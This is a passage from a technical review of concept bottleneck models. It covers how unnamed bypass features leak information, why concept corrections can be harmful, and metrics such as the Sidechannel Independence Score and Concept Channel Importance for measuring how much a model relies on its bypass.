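Espinosa Zarlenga draws the opposite conclusion from incompleteness. An accurate model needs some route for the information measured by $I(Y;X\mid C)$, so the useful question is which kinds of leakage leave the model's other properties intact.

On this view, the claim that leakage makes a model "uninterpretable" can't be tested until someone says what would count as evidence. Espinosa Zarlenga applies common measures. A hybrid CBM with 22 named units and 500 unnamed ones, trained with a special loss on the shortened CUB concept list, identified 73.3% of the birds. A strict bottleneck with independent training identified 47.6%. Both recognised the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each head used for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, almost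 as many as two strict models trained from different random starting points (4.45). Without the special loss, the hybrid shared only 2.01 with the strict model.

This shows that a model with a large bypass can weight its leading concepts much as a strict one does. The bypass could still matter a lot, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The accuracies suggest that it does, because if one model is right on nearly 26% more of the photographs, the two must disagree on at least a quarter of them.

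Espinosa Zarlenga also answers the objection that users can't reconstruct the model's reasoning. The reply is that when concepts are incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions, and that a partial explanation is still useful. The second point is fair, but the first rests on a confusion between the right answer and the model's answer. Incomplete concepts can't fully explain why a lesion is a melanoma, but if the model has a strict bottleneck and clean scores, a user can still reconstruct why it called the lesion a melanoma, even if the prediction was wrong.

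The constructive part of the paper defines *benign leakage* by two conditions. For a hybrid CBM with true concepts $C$, displayed scores $\hat C$ and bypass $Z$, they take this form:

$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y;Z\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

$$\text{Localisation:}\quad I(Y;\hat C_i\mid Z,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

The subscript $-i$ means "all concepts except number $i$". Sufficiency requires the bypass to contain all the information about the answer that the input adds to the true concepts. Localisation requires the information about a concept to be in that concept's own score. The left side of this condition is what the score adds given the bypass and the other scores, and the right side is what the true concept adds given the other true concepts. If the bypass also encodes the border of a lesion, the border score adds almost nothing, so localisation fails.

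The bypass for exclusive-or completely fails the localisation condition, which is meant to keep corrections working. Its two unnamed units already determine the answer, so a displayed score adds zero bits, while the true concept adds one bit. A bypass that compensates for a simple head can therefore break this condition.

Training can encourage sufficiency. Suppose the developer sets every concept to its true value and trains the head and the bypass to predict the answer. The lowest possible value of the usual classification loss is then

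$$H(Y\mid C,Z)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;Z\mid C).$$

The data fix the first term on the right, so lowering the loss further requires raising $I(Y;Z\mid C)$. Espinosa Zarlenga proves the equivalence for a head flexible enough to represent the best prediction. There is no matching proof for localisation, only the hypothesis that networks tend to learn simple solutions and that re-encoding a concept in the bypass is more complicated than using its score.

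Benign leakage is meant to make an accurate and correctable model possible, but the paper does not present the two conditions as a guarantee. According to the paper, no property of the representations alone can ensure that corrections work, because the result also depends on how the head uses them.

### A true correction that does harm

Four months later, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that corrections can do harm even under these conditions. Their Theorem 1 shows that when a model's concept predictor sometimes makes mistakes, replacing the predicted concept with its true value can raise the expected squared error by any chosen amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as desired. Espinosa Zarlenga is also an author of this paper, as is Christopher Banerji, who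 worked on the critical paper by Parisini and colleagues.

The proof constructs such a model. Here is a version about skin lesions. Let $C$ be 1 if the border is irregular and $U$ be 1 if the lesion is ulcerated, a property that no displayed concept covers. Each is present in half of all lesions, independently of the other. The model must predict the severity $Y=C+M\cdot U$, where $M$ is the weight on ulceration. Let $M=3$.

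The concept predictor gets the border wrong with probability $p=0.1$. If $E$ is 1 when it errs, the displayed score is $\hat C=C\oplus E$. The bypass is $Z=\hat C\oplus U$, so it doesn't encode ulceration directly, only whether ulceration differs from the border score. The head recovers ulceration by comparing the two, since $\hat C\oplus Z=U$, and outputs

$$\hat Y=\hat C+M\cdot(\hat C\oplus Z).$$

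Suppose a lesion has a regular border, no ulceration and a true severity of 0. The predictor mistakenly scores the border as irregular, so $\hat C=1$ and $Z=1\oplus 0=1$. The head computes $1\oplus 1=0$, which correctly indicates no ulceration, and outputs 1, for a squared error of 1. A dermatologist then corrects the border score to 0, but $Z$ stays at 1. The head now computes $0\oplus 1=1$, which wrongly indicates ulceration, and outputs 3, for a squared error of 9.

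The same thing happens whenever the predictor errs, whatever the values of $C$ and $U$. When the predictor is right, the correction changes nothing and the error is zero. The average squared error is therefore $p=0.1$ before correction and $M^2p=0.9$ after.

Localisation holds exactly. With $M=3$ the four possible severities are 0, 1, 3 and 4, so severity reveals the border, and $I(Y;C)$ is one bit. The bypass alone gives no information about $\hat C$, but the bypass and the severity together determine it, so $I(Y;\hat C\mid Z)$ is also one bit. Sufficiency is less exact. The concept leaves out one bit, the ulceration. Someone who knows $C$ and $Z$ would misjudge the ulceration whenever the predictor erred, so the bypass falls short by

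$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

At $p=0.1$ the shortfall is 0.47 bits, nearly half of what the bypass should supply, so this example alone doesn't meet the condition even approximately. A smaller error rate reduces the shortfall, and a larger $M$ keeps the harm high:

| Error rate $p$ | Weight $M$ | Sufficiency shortfall (bits) | Squared error before | Squared error after | Error if the model always output the average severity |
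|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 20.5 |
| 0.001 | 30 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 225.25 |

The harm is "unbounded" because it can grow with the severity scale, which has no limit. The last column shows that, relative to the spread of severities, the average error after correction shrinks as sufficiency improves, because fewer cases need correcting. This doesn't help the person who makes a correction, since every correction of a real mistake in this model still multiplies the squared error by $M^2$.

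The harm comes from how the bypass encodes ulceration. If $Z$ were $U$ and the head computed $\hat C+M\cdot Z$, the squared error before correction would still be 0.1, but correcting the border would reduce it to zero. At $p=0.1$ this model satisfies sufficiency exactly and misses localisation by 0.47 bits, because its border score is wrong one time in ten. The harmful model satisfies localisation exactly and misses sufficiency by 0.47 bits. A developer therefore can't tell from the size of the gaps which model is safe to correct.

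Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, give a more general account of what a correction is worth. They measure the average reduction in the classification loss when a user sets a group of concepts $S$ to their true values:

$$\text{average gain}=I(Y;C_S\mid X)+K_0-K_1$$

The first term is the information the true concepts add about the answer beyond what the input provides. It is zero if the photograph already determines the concepts, and positive if, for example, a doctor has also felt the lesion. $K_0$ is how far the model's original predictions are from the best possible ones given the input. $K_1$ is how far the corrected predictions are from the best possible ones given the input and the corrected concepts. Because the first term can't be negative, a correction does harm on average only when $K_1$ exceeds $K_0$ by more than that term, which means the head handles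 the corrected values worse than the original ones. A large $K_0$ can also make corrections look more useful because the original predictions were poor.

### What the theorem leaves standing

Theorem 1 rules out using the two conditions as a safety check. A developer who showed that a bypass satisfied both would still have to test what happens when users correct the scores. The theorem doesn't weaken the argument that a model with incomplete concepts needs some additional route to be accurate. It also doesn't contradict the claim that benign leakage makes a correctable model possible, since Espinosa Zarlenga had already said that the head matters too.

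Neither side's result restores a user's ability to reconstruct the decision. Sufficiency requires the bypass to carry everything relevant that the concepts omit, so if a model satisfies it and uses that information, users can't reconstruct its decisions from the displayed scores. Debot and Marra also point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still get much of its information from the bypass. Benign leakage was meant to protect the ability to correct a decision, which is separate from the ability to understand it.

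The theorem proves that a harmful model can exist, but it does not show that ordinary training produces one. The exclusive-or code in the bypass is an unusual way to store a single property, and a network might never learn it, though milder versions of the problem do occur. Verghese and colleagues found that correcting some of the concepts often increased the loss of hybrid CBMs trained on CUB, even when correcting all of them reduced it. They suggest that the head learns to rely on the usual pairings of scores and bypass values, including the predictor's mistakes. A correction that changes only the scores can give the head a combination that was rare or absent in training.

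## Switching the bypass off and comparing decisions

The source code shows whether a model has a bypass, but not how much the trained model relies on it. The most direct way to measure this reliance is to replace the bypass with something uninformative and count how many decisions change.

### Running the test

The developer needs the trained model, with its weights frozen, and a set of cases that played no part in training.

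1. Run each case normally, and record the displayed scores, the probabilities and the decision.
2. Keep the displayed scores as they are, and replace the bypass input with a value that doesn't depend on the case.
3. Run the head again and record the new probabilities and decision.
4. Count the cases in which the decision stays the same, and compare the accuracy of the two runs.

Debot and Marra call the normal run *default mode* and the other *bottleneck mode*, because only the concepts then differ from case to case, as in a strict bottleneck. In their general formula, the distribution of the bypass value given the input, $p(z\mid x)$, becomes a distribution $p(z)$ that is the same for every input:

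$$p_{\text{off}}(y\mid x)=\sum_{c,z}p(c\mid x)\,p(z)\,p(y\mid c,z)$$

The part the developer replaces depends on the design. In CMR, for example, the developer replaces the choice of rule. In a CEM, the developer replaces the pair of vectors behind each concept, but the displayed score must still mix them.

### Choosing the replacement

Zero is the easiest value to use, but often a bad one. In a CEM, setting both vectors behind each concept to zero makes their mixture zero whatever the concept's score. This removes the concepts' influence along with the bypass, so every case gets the same decision. Setting the variable weights of CBM-AUC to zero has the same effect.

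Replacing the bypass with zero can also mislead in a plain hybrid CBM, because the head may never have received a value near zero in training. Suppose a model's head computes the melanoma logit as $-6+2\times(\text{border score})+z$, and the bypass value $z$ lies between 4.9 and 5.1 for every lesion, so it hardly distinguishes one lesion from another. Replacing $z$ with its mean, 5, gives $-1+2\times(\text{border score})$, and the decision can change only for lesions with border scores between 0.45 and 0.55. Replacing $z$ with zero gives a logit of −4 at most, so the model classifies every lesion as benign. The zero test would suggest heavy reliance on the bypass, even though it only removed a nearly constant offset that was present throughout training.

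Setting the bypass output to zero is a fair choice if the head has been trained to work without the bypass, as in PCBM-h, where the developer trains the concept part before adding the residual.

The mean over the training data avoids the problem of the missing constant, but real cases may never produce that value. If an unnamed unit is always close to −1 or 1, its mean could be 0, and a neural network's response to 0 would be arbitrary. Using real values from other cases avoids this. The developer runs the head once for each of these values, averages the resulting probabilities and bases the decision on the average. Each value is realistic by itself, but it may not fit the concept scores of the case it is paired with.

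The mean and the borrowed values can lead to opposite decisions, even with a linear head. Suppose $z$ is 6 for one lesion in five and −1.5 for the others, so that its mean is 0, and suppose the concepts contribute 0.5 to the logit. With the mean in place, the probability of melanoma is $\sigma(0.5)=0.62$. With borrowed values, the average probability is

$$0.2\,\sigma(6.5)+0.8\,\sigma(-1)=0.41,$$

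and the decision is "benign". Neither answer is a mistake. A switch-off result therefore means little unless the developer also states the replacement.

Zabounidis and colleagues proposed an early version of the test in 2023, called random residual intervention. They inject arbitrary values into the bypass and measure the model's accuracy. If the concepts are complete and the bypass doesn't duplicate them, they expect accuracy to hold. If the concepts are useful but incomplete, they expect it to fall, and if the concepts are useless, they expect it to drop almost to chance. A fall in accuracy doesn't prove a defect, because overwriting a bypass that supplies only missing information would also lower accuracy.

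A developer who can still change the training can also use a learned constant as the replacement. This is a set of trainable numbers, the same for every case, that the head learns to work with. It usually takes less computation than averaging over the data, and for some designs it lets the model do more in bottleneck mode. In CMR, averaging over the selector's choices still means applying one rule at a time, without certainty about which one. Debot and Marra instead let the model apply its whole rulebook in bottleneck mode and output "yes" if any rule gives "yes".

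### The Sidechannel Independence Score

Debot and Marra summarise the comparison in one number, the *Sidechannel Independence Score* (SIS). It is the share of cases in which the decision is the same with the bypass on and off. If $y_x$ is the normal decision for input $x$ and $\bar y_x$ is the decision in bottleneck mode, then

$$\text{SIS}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}[y_x=\bar y_x]\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An SIS of 60% means that switching off the bypass changes four decisions in ten.

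The gap in accuracy between the two modes can't exceed $1-\text{SIS}$, because the decisions differ on every case that the model gets right in one mode and wrong in the other. But two modes can be equally accurate and still disagree often, if they make their mistakes on different cases, so comparing accuracies can't replace comparing decisions.

A model that gives one answer most of the time can have a high SIS even if it needs the bypass to give any other answer. Suppose a screening model normally calls 95% of lesions benign and the rest melanoma, but calls all of them benign when the bypass is off. Its SIS is 95%, although switching off the bypass removed every melanoma warning. Reporting separate scores for lesions normally called benign (100%) and those normally called melanoma (0%) would reveal this.

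Debot and Marra address a related problem in their digit-addition task, where the model treats each of the 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, as a separate yes-or-no output. If the model answers 7 in one mode and 9 in the other, 17 of the 19 outputs still agree, so scoring them separately would give 89% agreement even though the answer changed. They therefore use a stricter version of SIS that scores all 19 outputs of a case together.

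The score from a test set is an estimate, and the paper's example of its precision is wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured score, $\widehat{\text{SIS}}$, misses the true one by $\epsilon$ or more when there are $n$ independent cases:

$$P\big(|\widehat{\text{SIS}}-\text{SIS}|\ge\epsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

For a measured SIS of 60% on 1,000 cases, Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. But with $n=1000$ and $\epsilon=0.02$ the right-hand side is 0.90, so the inequality allows a miss of that size up to 90% of the time. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives

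$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times1000}}=0.043,$$

and the interval is 55.7% to 64.3%. An interval of plus or minus 2 points would take about 4,600 cases. The usual normal approximation is less cautious than Hoeffding's inequality, and even that gives plus or minus 3 points for 1,000 cases. The correction matters most for scores broken down by diagnosis, where a test set may hold only a few dozen examples of the disease.

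### Models that use a bypass they don't need

Debot and Marra measured SIS on two datasets, chosen to differ in whether the concepts are enough to determine the decision. CelebA has 200,000 celebrity photographs with labelled facial attributes. Three attributes ("male", "young" and "attractive") served as the decisions and the others as concepts, which do not fully determine the decisions. In MNIST-Addition, the digit-addition task, the concepts are the digits, and they fully determine the sum.

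They trained five designs: a CEM, CMR, DCR, and two hybrid CBMs, one with a neural-network head and one with a linear head. To keep leakage out of the results, they rounded every concept score to "present" or "absent" before passing it to the head, and they stopped the decision loss from adjusting the concept predictor. Without these precautions, a model with leaky scores could make all the same decisions with the bypass off and get a high SIS despite the leakage, because the switch-off test doesn't change the displayed scores.

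Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on MNIST-Addition with flexible heads. There, the concepts were sufficient and the head could have combined them, so neither incomplete concepts nor an overly simple head can explain the result. A likelier explanation is that the ordinary training loss is the same for two routes that give equally good answers, so nothing discourages the model from using the bypass.

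The experiment may have exaggerated the effect because the two groups of models had different replacements for their vector bypasses. Debot and Marra used the mean in models trained without their penalty and a learned constant in models trained with it. The penalised models had therefore been trained with their replacement, while the ordinary models first received theirs in the test. Some decisions in the ordinary models could have changed because the input was unfamiliar, rather than because useful information was lost. Scoring the ordinary models again with bypass values borrowed from real cases would help to separate the two explanations.

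### A penalty on disagreement

To raise SIS, Debot and Marra add a term to the training objective that penalises any difference between the two modes. In simplified notation, training maximises

$$\log p(y\mid x)+\alpha\log p(c\mid x)-\beta\,\text{DIV}\big(p(y\mid x),\,p_{\text{off}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The first two terms reward right answers and right concepts. DIV measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. One option for DIV is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no decision is the difference between the two probabilities. The developer chooses the weight $\beta$ based on how much accuracy they are willing to give up for agreement. Debot and Marra tried values from 0 to 5.

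The loss in accuracy was sometimes very small. The linear hybrid lost about 0.2 points on CelebA, and on MNIST-Addition the flexible designs could reach high accuracy while making almost no use of the bypass. So the ordinary versions of these models had been relying on unnamed features that improved their accuracy little or not at all.

Designs with simple heads still traded accuracy against independence on addition. Surprisingly, so did CMR, even though a rulebook can express addition. A sum of 9, for instance, needs ten rules, one for each ordered pair of digits that adds up to 9. Training failed to find such rules. When Debot and Marra gave CMR rules from decision trees fitted to the true concept labels, it achieved nearly perfect accuracy and independence. A poor trade-off between accuracy and SIS can therefore come from the training method rather than a limit of the architecture.

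The penalty also made the models respond more to concept corrections. But in a model with graded scores and joint training, the penalty could easily be reduced by moving the hidden information from the bypass into the displayed scores. This would raise SIS but make the scores less trustworthy.

### Bypass dropout

Another way to make a model depend less on its bypass is to disable the bypass at random during training. Kalampalikis and colleagues use this in CREAM, the model they present in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*. If $q$ is the probability of disabling the whole bypass, the expected training loss is

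$$(1-q)\,L_{\text{on}}+q\,L_{\text{off}},$$

where $L_{\text{on}}$ and $L_{\text{off}}$ are the losses with the bypass on and off. At $q=0$ nothing pushes the model to use its concepts. At $q=1$ the bypass never takes part, and the model trains as a strict bottleneck. Values in between make the head learn to manage in both conditions, so the value that training uses for "off", often zero, is also a fair replacement in a later switch-off test.

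Debot and Marra compared an adapted version of dropout with their penalty on CelebA, using the hybrid with a neural-network head. Dropout raised SIS, but only as far as it could without reducing accuracy. The formula suggests this is because dropout rewards correct answers with the bypass off but doesn't penalize different answers with it on. When the concepts don't determine the answer, the best policy under dropout is to guess with the bypass off and use the unnamed features with it on. The penalty applies to the difference itself, so training with it will sacrifice some correct answers to make the two settings agree more often.

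They also tried splitting the head into a concept part and a bypass part and training the concept part to predict the answer on its own. This raised SIS only slightly. The bypass part can still override the concept part, however well the concept part predicts on its own.

A developer might still reasonably prefer dropout if the aim is an accurate model that uses its concepts where they suffice. The penalty is better suited to a model whose decisions a user can predict from the concepts.

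### The concepts' share of the gain

Kalampalikis and colleagues measure reliance with *Concept Channel Importance* (CCI), the concepts' share of the model's total predictive gain. That gain is the model's improvement over a prediction that uses neither the concepts nor the bypass.

Dividing the gain between two sources is awkward when they overlap, since whichever source comes first gets the credit for what they share. Shapley values, which come from game theory, settle this by averaging over every possible order. With two sources there are only two orders. Let $v(S)$ be the model's predictive performance when it uses only the sources in $S$, and write $C$ for the concepts and $Z$ for the bypass. The concepts' value is the average of what they add when they come first and what they add when the bypass is already there:

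$$\phi_C=\tfrac12\big[v(C)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(C,Z)-v(Z)\big]$$

The bypass's value $\phi_Z$ has the same form with $C$ and $Z$ exchanged. The two values add up to the total gain, $v(C,Z)-v(\varnothing)$, so the share is

$$\text{CCI}=\frac{\phi_C}{\phi_C+\phi_Z}.$$

CCI needs one more run than SIS, with the concepts disabled and the bypass on, so it depends on two choices of replacement instead of one.

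Kalampalikis and colleagues tested CREAM with a deliberately incomplete concept list on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of ten types of clothing. The true concepts support an accuracy of only 60.0%. A head would score this if each type of clothing had a fixed set of concepts and those concepts sorted the ten equally common types into six groups.

| Model on incomplete FashionMNIST | Accuracy |
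|---|---|
| Best possible from the true concepts | 60.0% |
| CREAM without the bypass | 57.1% |
| CREAM with the bypass | 92.4% |
| Unrestricted classifier | 92.7% |

The bypass brings CREAM within 0.3 points of the unrestricted classifier. That is 32.4 points above the most the true concepts could support, so for roughly a third of the pictures the right answer depends on something other than the named concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller excess on animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts kept. A linear head given the true concepts identified 76.2% of the animals, and the model with a bypass identified 91.8%. Comparing a model with the ceiling for its concepts doesn't require a replacement value for the bypass, but it gives only a minimum for how much the model relies on it.

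Bypass dropout raises CREAM's CCI because it makes the model better at predicting from the concepts alone, which increases $v(C)$. Kalampalikis and colleagues use a threshold CCI of 0.5, at which the concepts and the bypass contribute equally. This threshold is a convention, and a developer who adopts it should explain why it suits the task.

Two invented models show the difficulty. Both are right 10% of the time with neither source and 92% of the time with both:

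| | Concepts only | Bypass only | CCI | What SIS must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 57% | 40% | 0.60 | At most 65% |
| Model B | 92% | 92% | 0.50 | At least 84% |

For model A, the concepts add 47 points when they come first and 52 when they come last. The average, 49.5, is 0.60 of the total gain of 82. The model passes the threshold comfortably, yet switching off its bypass lowers accuracy by 35 points and must change at least 35% of its decisions. Model B only just reaches the threshold because its two sources are fully redundant and the Shapley formula splits the credit evenly. Switching off its bypass doesn't lower accuracy and can change at most 16% of its decisions, since each mode is wrong only 8% of the time.

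So the model with the higher CCI depends more on its bypass for its decisions. A threshold on SIS would be just as arbitrary, but users could understand it directly. A hospital could discuss the claim that "at least 95% of decisions stay the same without the unnamed features", while "the concepts supply at least half of the predictive gain" is much harder to connect to any one diagnosis.

Deleting the bypass also gives a perfect share. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose developers dropped its uninterpreted remainder. This made the concept contribution 1.0 by construction, but the model's score on HellaSwag, which tests choosing plausible sentence endings, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. Reports that measure reliance should therefore also give accuracy.

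### The completeness score

An older measure looks similar but answers a different question. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), define a completeness score as the fraction of the available information about the answer that the concepts contain:

$$\tau=\frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C,X)}$$

$\tau$ runs from 0, when the concepts give no information about the answer, to 1, when the input adds no information about the answer beyond what the concepts give. In the majority task with two of three concepts named, the concepts provide half a bit and the input provides the full bit needed to determine the answer, so $\tau=0.5$.

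To estimate the score, Havasi and colleagues also switch off the bypass, but they don't use a constant. They train a small neural network to guess the bypass value from the concepts, $q(z\mid c)$, and give the head that guess. If $L_X$ is the average log loss when the bypass value comes from the input and $L_C$ is the average log loss when it comes from the guess, then

$$\tau\approx\frac{H(Y)-L_C}{H(Y)-L_X}.$$

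They suggest using the score to see how much a model relies on its bypass, and they take heavy reliance as a sign that key concepts are missing. Debot and Marra object that a model can rely completely on its bypass and still have a completeness score of 1. Their example is a linear head that uses only one unnamed unit. If the concepts determine that unit's value, the small network can predict it perfectly, so $L_C$ equals $L_X$ and $\tau$ is 1. But replacing the unit with a constant would give every case the same answer, and SIS would fall to the share of cases that normally receive that answer.

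The objection is right about reliance, but the completeness score can still help a developer decide what to repair when it is used with SIS. If SIS is low and completeness is high, the concept list is probably adequate, and the bypass is either duplicating the concepts or compensating for a head that is too simple. A penalty or a more flexible head may then remove the dependence with little loss of accuracy. If both are low, adding concepts is more likely to help. A low completeness score can also mean that the small network predicts poorly, so it is worth training a larger one before paying experts to label new concepts.

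Debot and Marra also explain why they don't use $q(z\mid c)$ in their own bottleneck mode. It would let a simple head solve harder tasks with the bypass off, but only by putting a neural network between the concepts and the decision. The user could then no longer read how the decision was calculated from the concepts, which was the reason for using a simple head.

### What agreement leaves open

Getting the same answer for a case in both modes doesn't show that the normal prediction rests on the concepts, although Debot and Marra treat it that way. Bottleneck mode shows what the head would decide if it had only the concepts. In the normal run it also has the unnamed features, and it may reach the same answer from those alone. A head could ignore the concepts whenever the bypass carries its usual values and use them only when it receives the replacement. Its SIS could then be 100%, even though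 a dermatologist who corrected a concept in normal use would see no change in the diagnosis.

Training can push a model towards this because the penalty rewards agreement between the modes, and a model can achieve that by computing the answer twice, once through each route. Debot and Marra's penalised models responded more to corrections, which suggests that this wasn't the main outcome in their experiments, but finding out requires a test that changes the concepts. The size of the bypass matters too. When Marcou and colleagues gave a model 500 unnamed units and no training on corrected concepts, correcting the concepts left its accuracy almost unchanged.

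SIS also ignores changes in probability that don't cross the decision threshold. If the probability of melanoma is 0.98 with the bypass on and 0.69 with it off, the decision is the same, so the case counts as full agreement. But a doctor might send a patient straight to surgery at 0.98 and for another opinion at 0.69. The test already produces both probabilities, so recording the average change across cases alongside the number of changed decisions requires no extra model runs.

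A developer who wants the concepts to determine every decision can leave the bypass off, which makes the model a strict bottleneck. If the SIS is high, this changes few decisions. With an SIS of 98%, it changes 2% of them and lowers accuracy by at most 2 points. If the developer keeps the bypass on because those 2 points matter, the user needs to know which cases they come from. Running both modes on every new case would identify them, and the display could mark any diagnosis that changes when the unnamed features are removed.

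## Changing the displayed concepts while the bypass stays fixed

The switch-off test shows what a model would decide without its unnamed features. In normal use those features are present, and a user who corrects a score needs to know whether the correction will change the decision. A developer can test this by changing the displayed scores while keeping the bypass fixed.

### The protocol

1. Run each test case normally, and save the displayed scores, the bypass values, the probabilities and the decision.
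2. Choose the concepts to change. They can be a single concept, a group such as all the wing colours, a random subset or the whole list.
3. Set them to their true values, to false values or to random ones.
4. Run the head again on the new scores and the saved bypass values.
5. Record whether the decision changed, how far its probability moved and whether the new decision is right.

The values that stay fixed are the ones the switch-off test replaces, such as the selected rule in CMR. In a CEM, the two vectors behind each concept stay fixed, so the edit changes only how the score mixes them.

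Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), turn the test into a single number, which they call *intervenability*. It is the average reduction in the loss on the decision:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c'\sim\pi}\big[L(\hat y,y)-L(\hat y',y)\big]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the normal prediction, $\hat y'$ is the prediction after the edit, and $\pi$ is the rule for choosing the edited values $c'$. The rule may insert true values, a user's beliefs or anything else, and it may depend on the case. A model's intervenability can be high under one rule and low under another, so a developer has to report the rule along with the figure.

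As in the switch-off test, accuracy can stay the same while many decisions change, so step 5 records both.

### Which value means "present"

If the head takes probabilities, a concept can be corrected by setting it to 1 for "present" or 0 for "absent". For heads that take logits, Koh and colleagues set the concept to the 95th or 5th percentile of the training logits, a rule they call ad hoc. They suspected that this rule made corrections less effective, so they trained another joint model on the bird photographs with a head that took probabilities. Corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

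The percentile rule can fail for rare concepts. Suppose 2% of training lesions have a blue-whitish veil and the model ranks them all above the rest. The 95th percentile then falls among lesions without a veil, so a dermatologist who marks the veil as present inserts a typical value for "absent". CUB comes close to this limit, because a concept needed to be present in only ten of the 200 species (5%) to enter the 112-concept list. Using the median logit of the training cases that have the concept would avoid the problem.

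Other experimenters insert different values. Espinosa Zarlenga inserts logits of 5 and −5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007. Marcou and colleagues use percentiles for their own model but 1 and 0 for the CEMs they compare it with. Part of the difference between two models on the same graph may therefore come from the inserted values.

### Correcting errors and inserting them

Correcting a score has no effect if the score was already right. The strict bottlenecks that Koh and colleagues trained on CUB got only about 3% of the concept labels wrong, which leaves little to correct. If a model rounds its scores and makes no concept mistakes, correction changes nothing, even though the scores determine every decision. The result of a correction test therefore reflects both how often the scores are wrong and how much the decision depends on them.

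Deliberately inserting errors can show how much a model depends on a concept, even if it rarely gets that concept wrong. Suppose a model gets the border wrong on 50 of 1,000 lesions. Correcting the border can change at most 50 decisions, whether or not the model has a bypass. Reversing the border score changes the head's input for all 1,000 lesions. If the reversal changes 400 decisions in a strict bottleneck and 20 in a hybrid CBM with the same scores, the hybrid depends far less on the border.

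Koh and colleagues, Espinosa Zarlenga, Marcou and colleagues, and Verghese and colleagues all insert true concept values, because they want to know whether a knowledgeable user could improve the model. An auditor can learn more about what the decision depends on by inserting false values. This also tests what happens when users are mistaken, a case Koh and colleagues exclude by assuming that experts always identify concepts correctly. A dominant bypass limits both the harm from a user's mistakes and the benefit from correct interventions.

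### Reading an intervention curve

Researchers usually present the results as an *intervention curve*, with the number or share of corrected concepts on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. They correct the concepts in a fixed order or average over random orders. For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues chose a fixed order using validation data, and correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, they corrected groups of concepts in random order and skipped any concept that wasn't visible in the photograph. They had to correct several groups to get a large gain.

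A flat curve suggests that the bypass dominates, and with a linear head the reason is simple arithmetic. Let the melanoma logit be

$$\ell=b+\sum_i w_ic_i+rz,$$

with concept scores $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and a bypass contribution $rz$. The lowest logit that any set of concept scores can produce is

$$\ell_{\min}=b+rz+\sum_i\min(w_i,0).$$

If $\ell_{\min}$ is above zero, no edit can change the diagnosis from melanoma. For example, with $b=-1$ and two concepts weighted 2 and 1, the logit can range from −1 to 2, so the concepts determine the diagnosis. A bypass contribution of 3 moves the range to between 2 and 5, and the model then gives melanoma a probability of at least 0.88 whatever the concept scores are. A developer with a linear head can count these cases exactly, without sampling any edits.

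Experimental results are consistent with the arithmetic. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that concept edits have no effect when CCI, the concepts' share of the predictive gain, is near zero. In its clothing experiment, models with a higher CCI had steeper curves.

But a flat curve can have other causes. The scores may contain few errors, or the inserted values may be unsuitable. The way a strict bottleneck was trained can also keep corrections from helping. When Koh and colleagues trained a knee model jointly with a very low weight on the concepts ($\lambda=0.01$), its scores matched the named concepts less well, and replacing them with the true values made the error slightly worse. Corrections also helped less with a linear head than with a three-layer one, a difference they couldn't explain. A useful control is a strict bottleneck with the same concepts and type of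 head and similar concept accuracy. If its curve rises while the hybrid's stays flat, the bypass is the likely reason.

A falling curve usually points to leakage. On the clothing pictures with an incomplete concept list, the accuracy of an ordinary CBM without a bypass fell from 91.2% to about 60%, the highest accuracy the true concepts allow, as the experimenters inserted true values. The corrections had overwritten the extra information in the scores. Laguna and colleagues found that corrections also harmed a post-hoc CBM on synthetic data with missing concepts, and that adding a residual did not solve the problem.

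A rising curve is the easiest to misread. For example, a bird classifier's head might use the named concepts to predict the family and the unnamed features to predict the species within it. Correcting the concepts moves many birds into the right family, so accuracy rises, but the bypass still determines which species is chosen within each family. Debot and Marra warn about this situation.

The right-hand end of the curve, where every displayed concept has been set to its true value, can show whether the bypass is still supplying useful information. After Marcou and colleagues corrected all 22 concepts on CUB-Incomplete, their model identified more than 90% of the birds. A linear classifier given only the 22 true values identified 84.9%, so the bypass was still contributing.

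The accuracy at that end is weaker evidence of the model's skill. An unrestricted classifier identified only 64.8% of the same birds, so the corrections supplied information that the network had failed to extract from the photographs. In this version of CUB, the "true" values come from a vote within each species, so inserting them reveals part of the answer. A doctor who corrects a score by looking at the same image as the model might add much less information.

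### A bypass that follows the correction

How strongly a model responds to corrected concepts depends partly on the size of its bypass. Marcou and colleagues compared bypasses of 20 and 500 unnamed units on CUB-Incomplete. When training had not included cases with corrected concepts, correcting concepts improved accuracy with 20 units but barely changed it with 500. When training had included such cases, accuracy rose strongly and similarly at both sizes. The models recognised the concepts about equally well, so the differences came from how the rest of the network used the corrected values.

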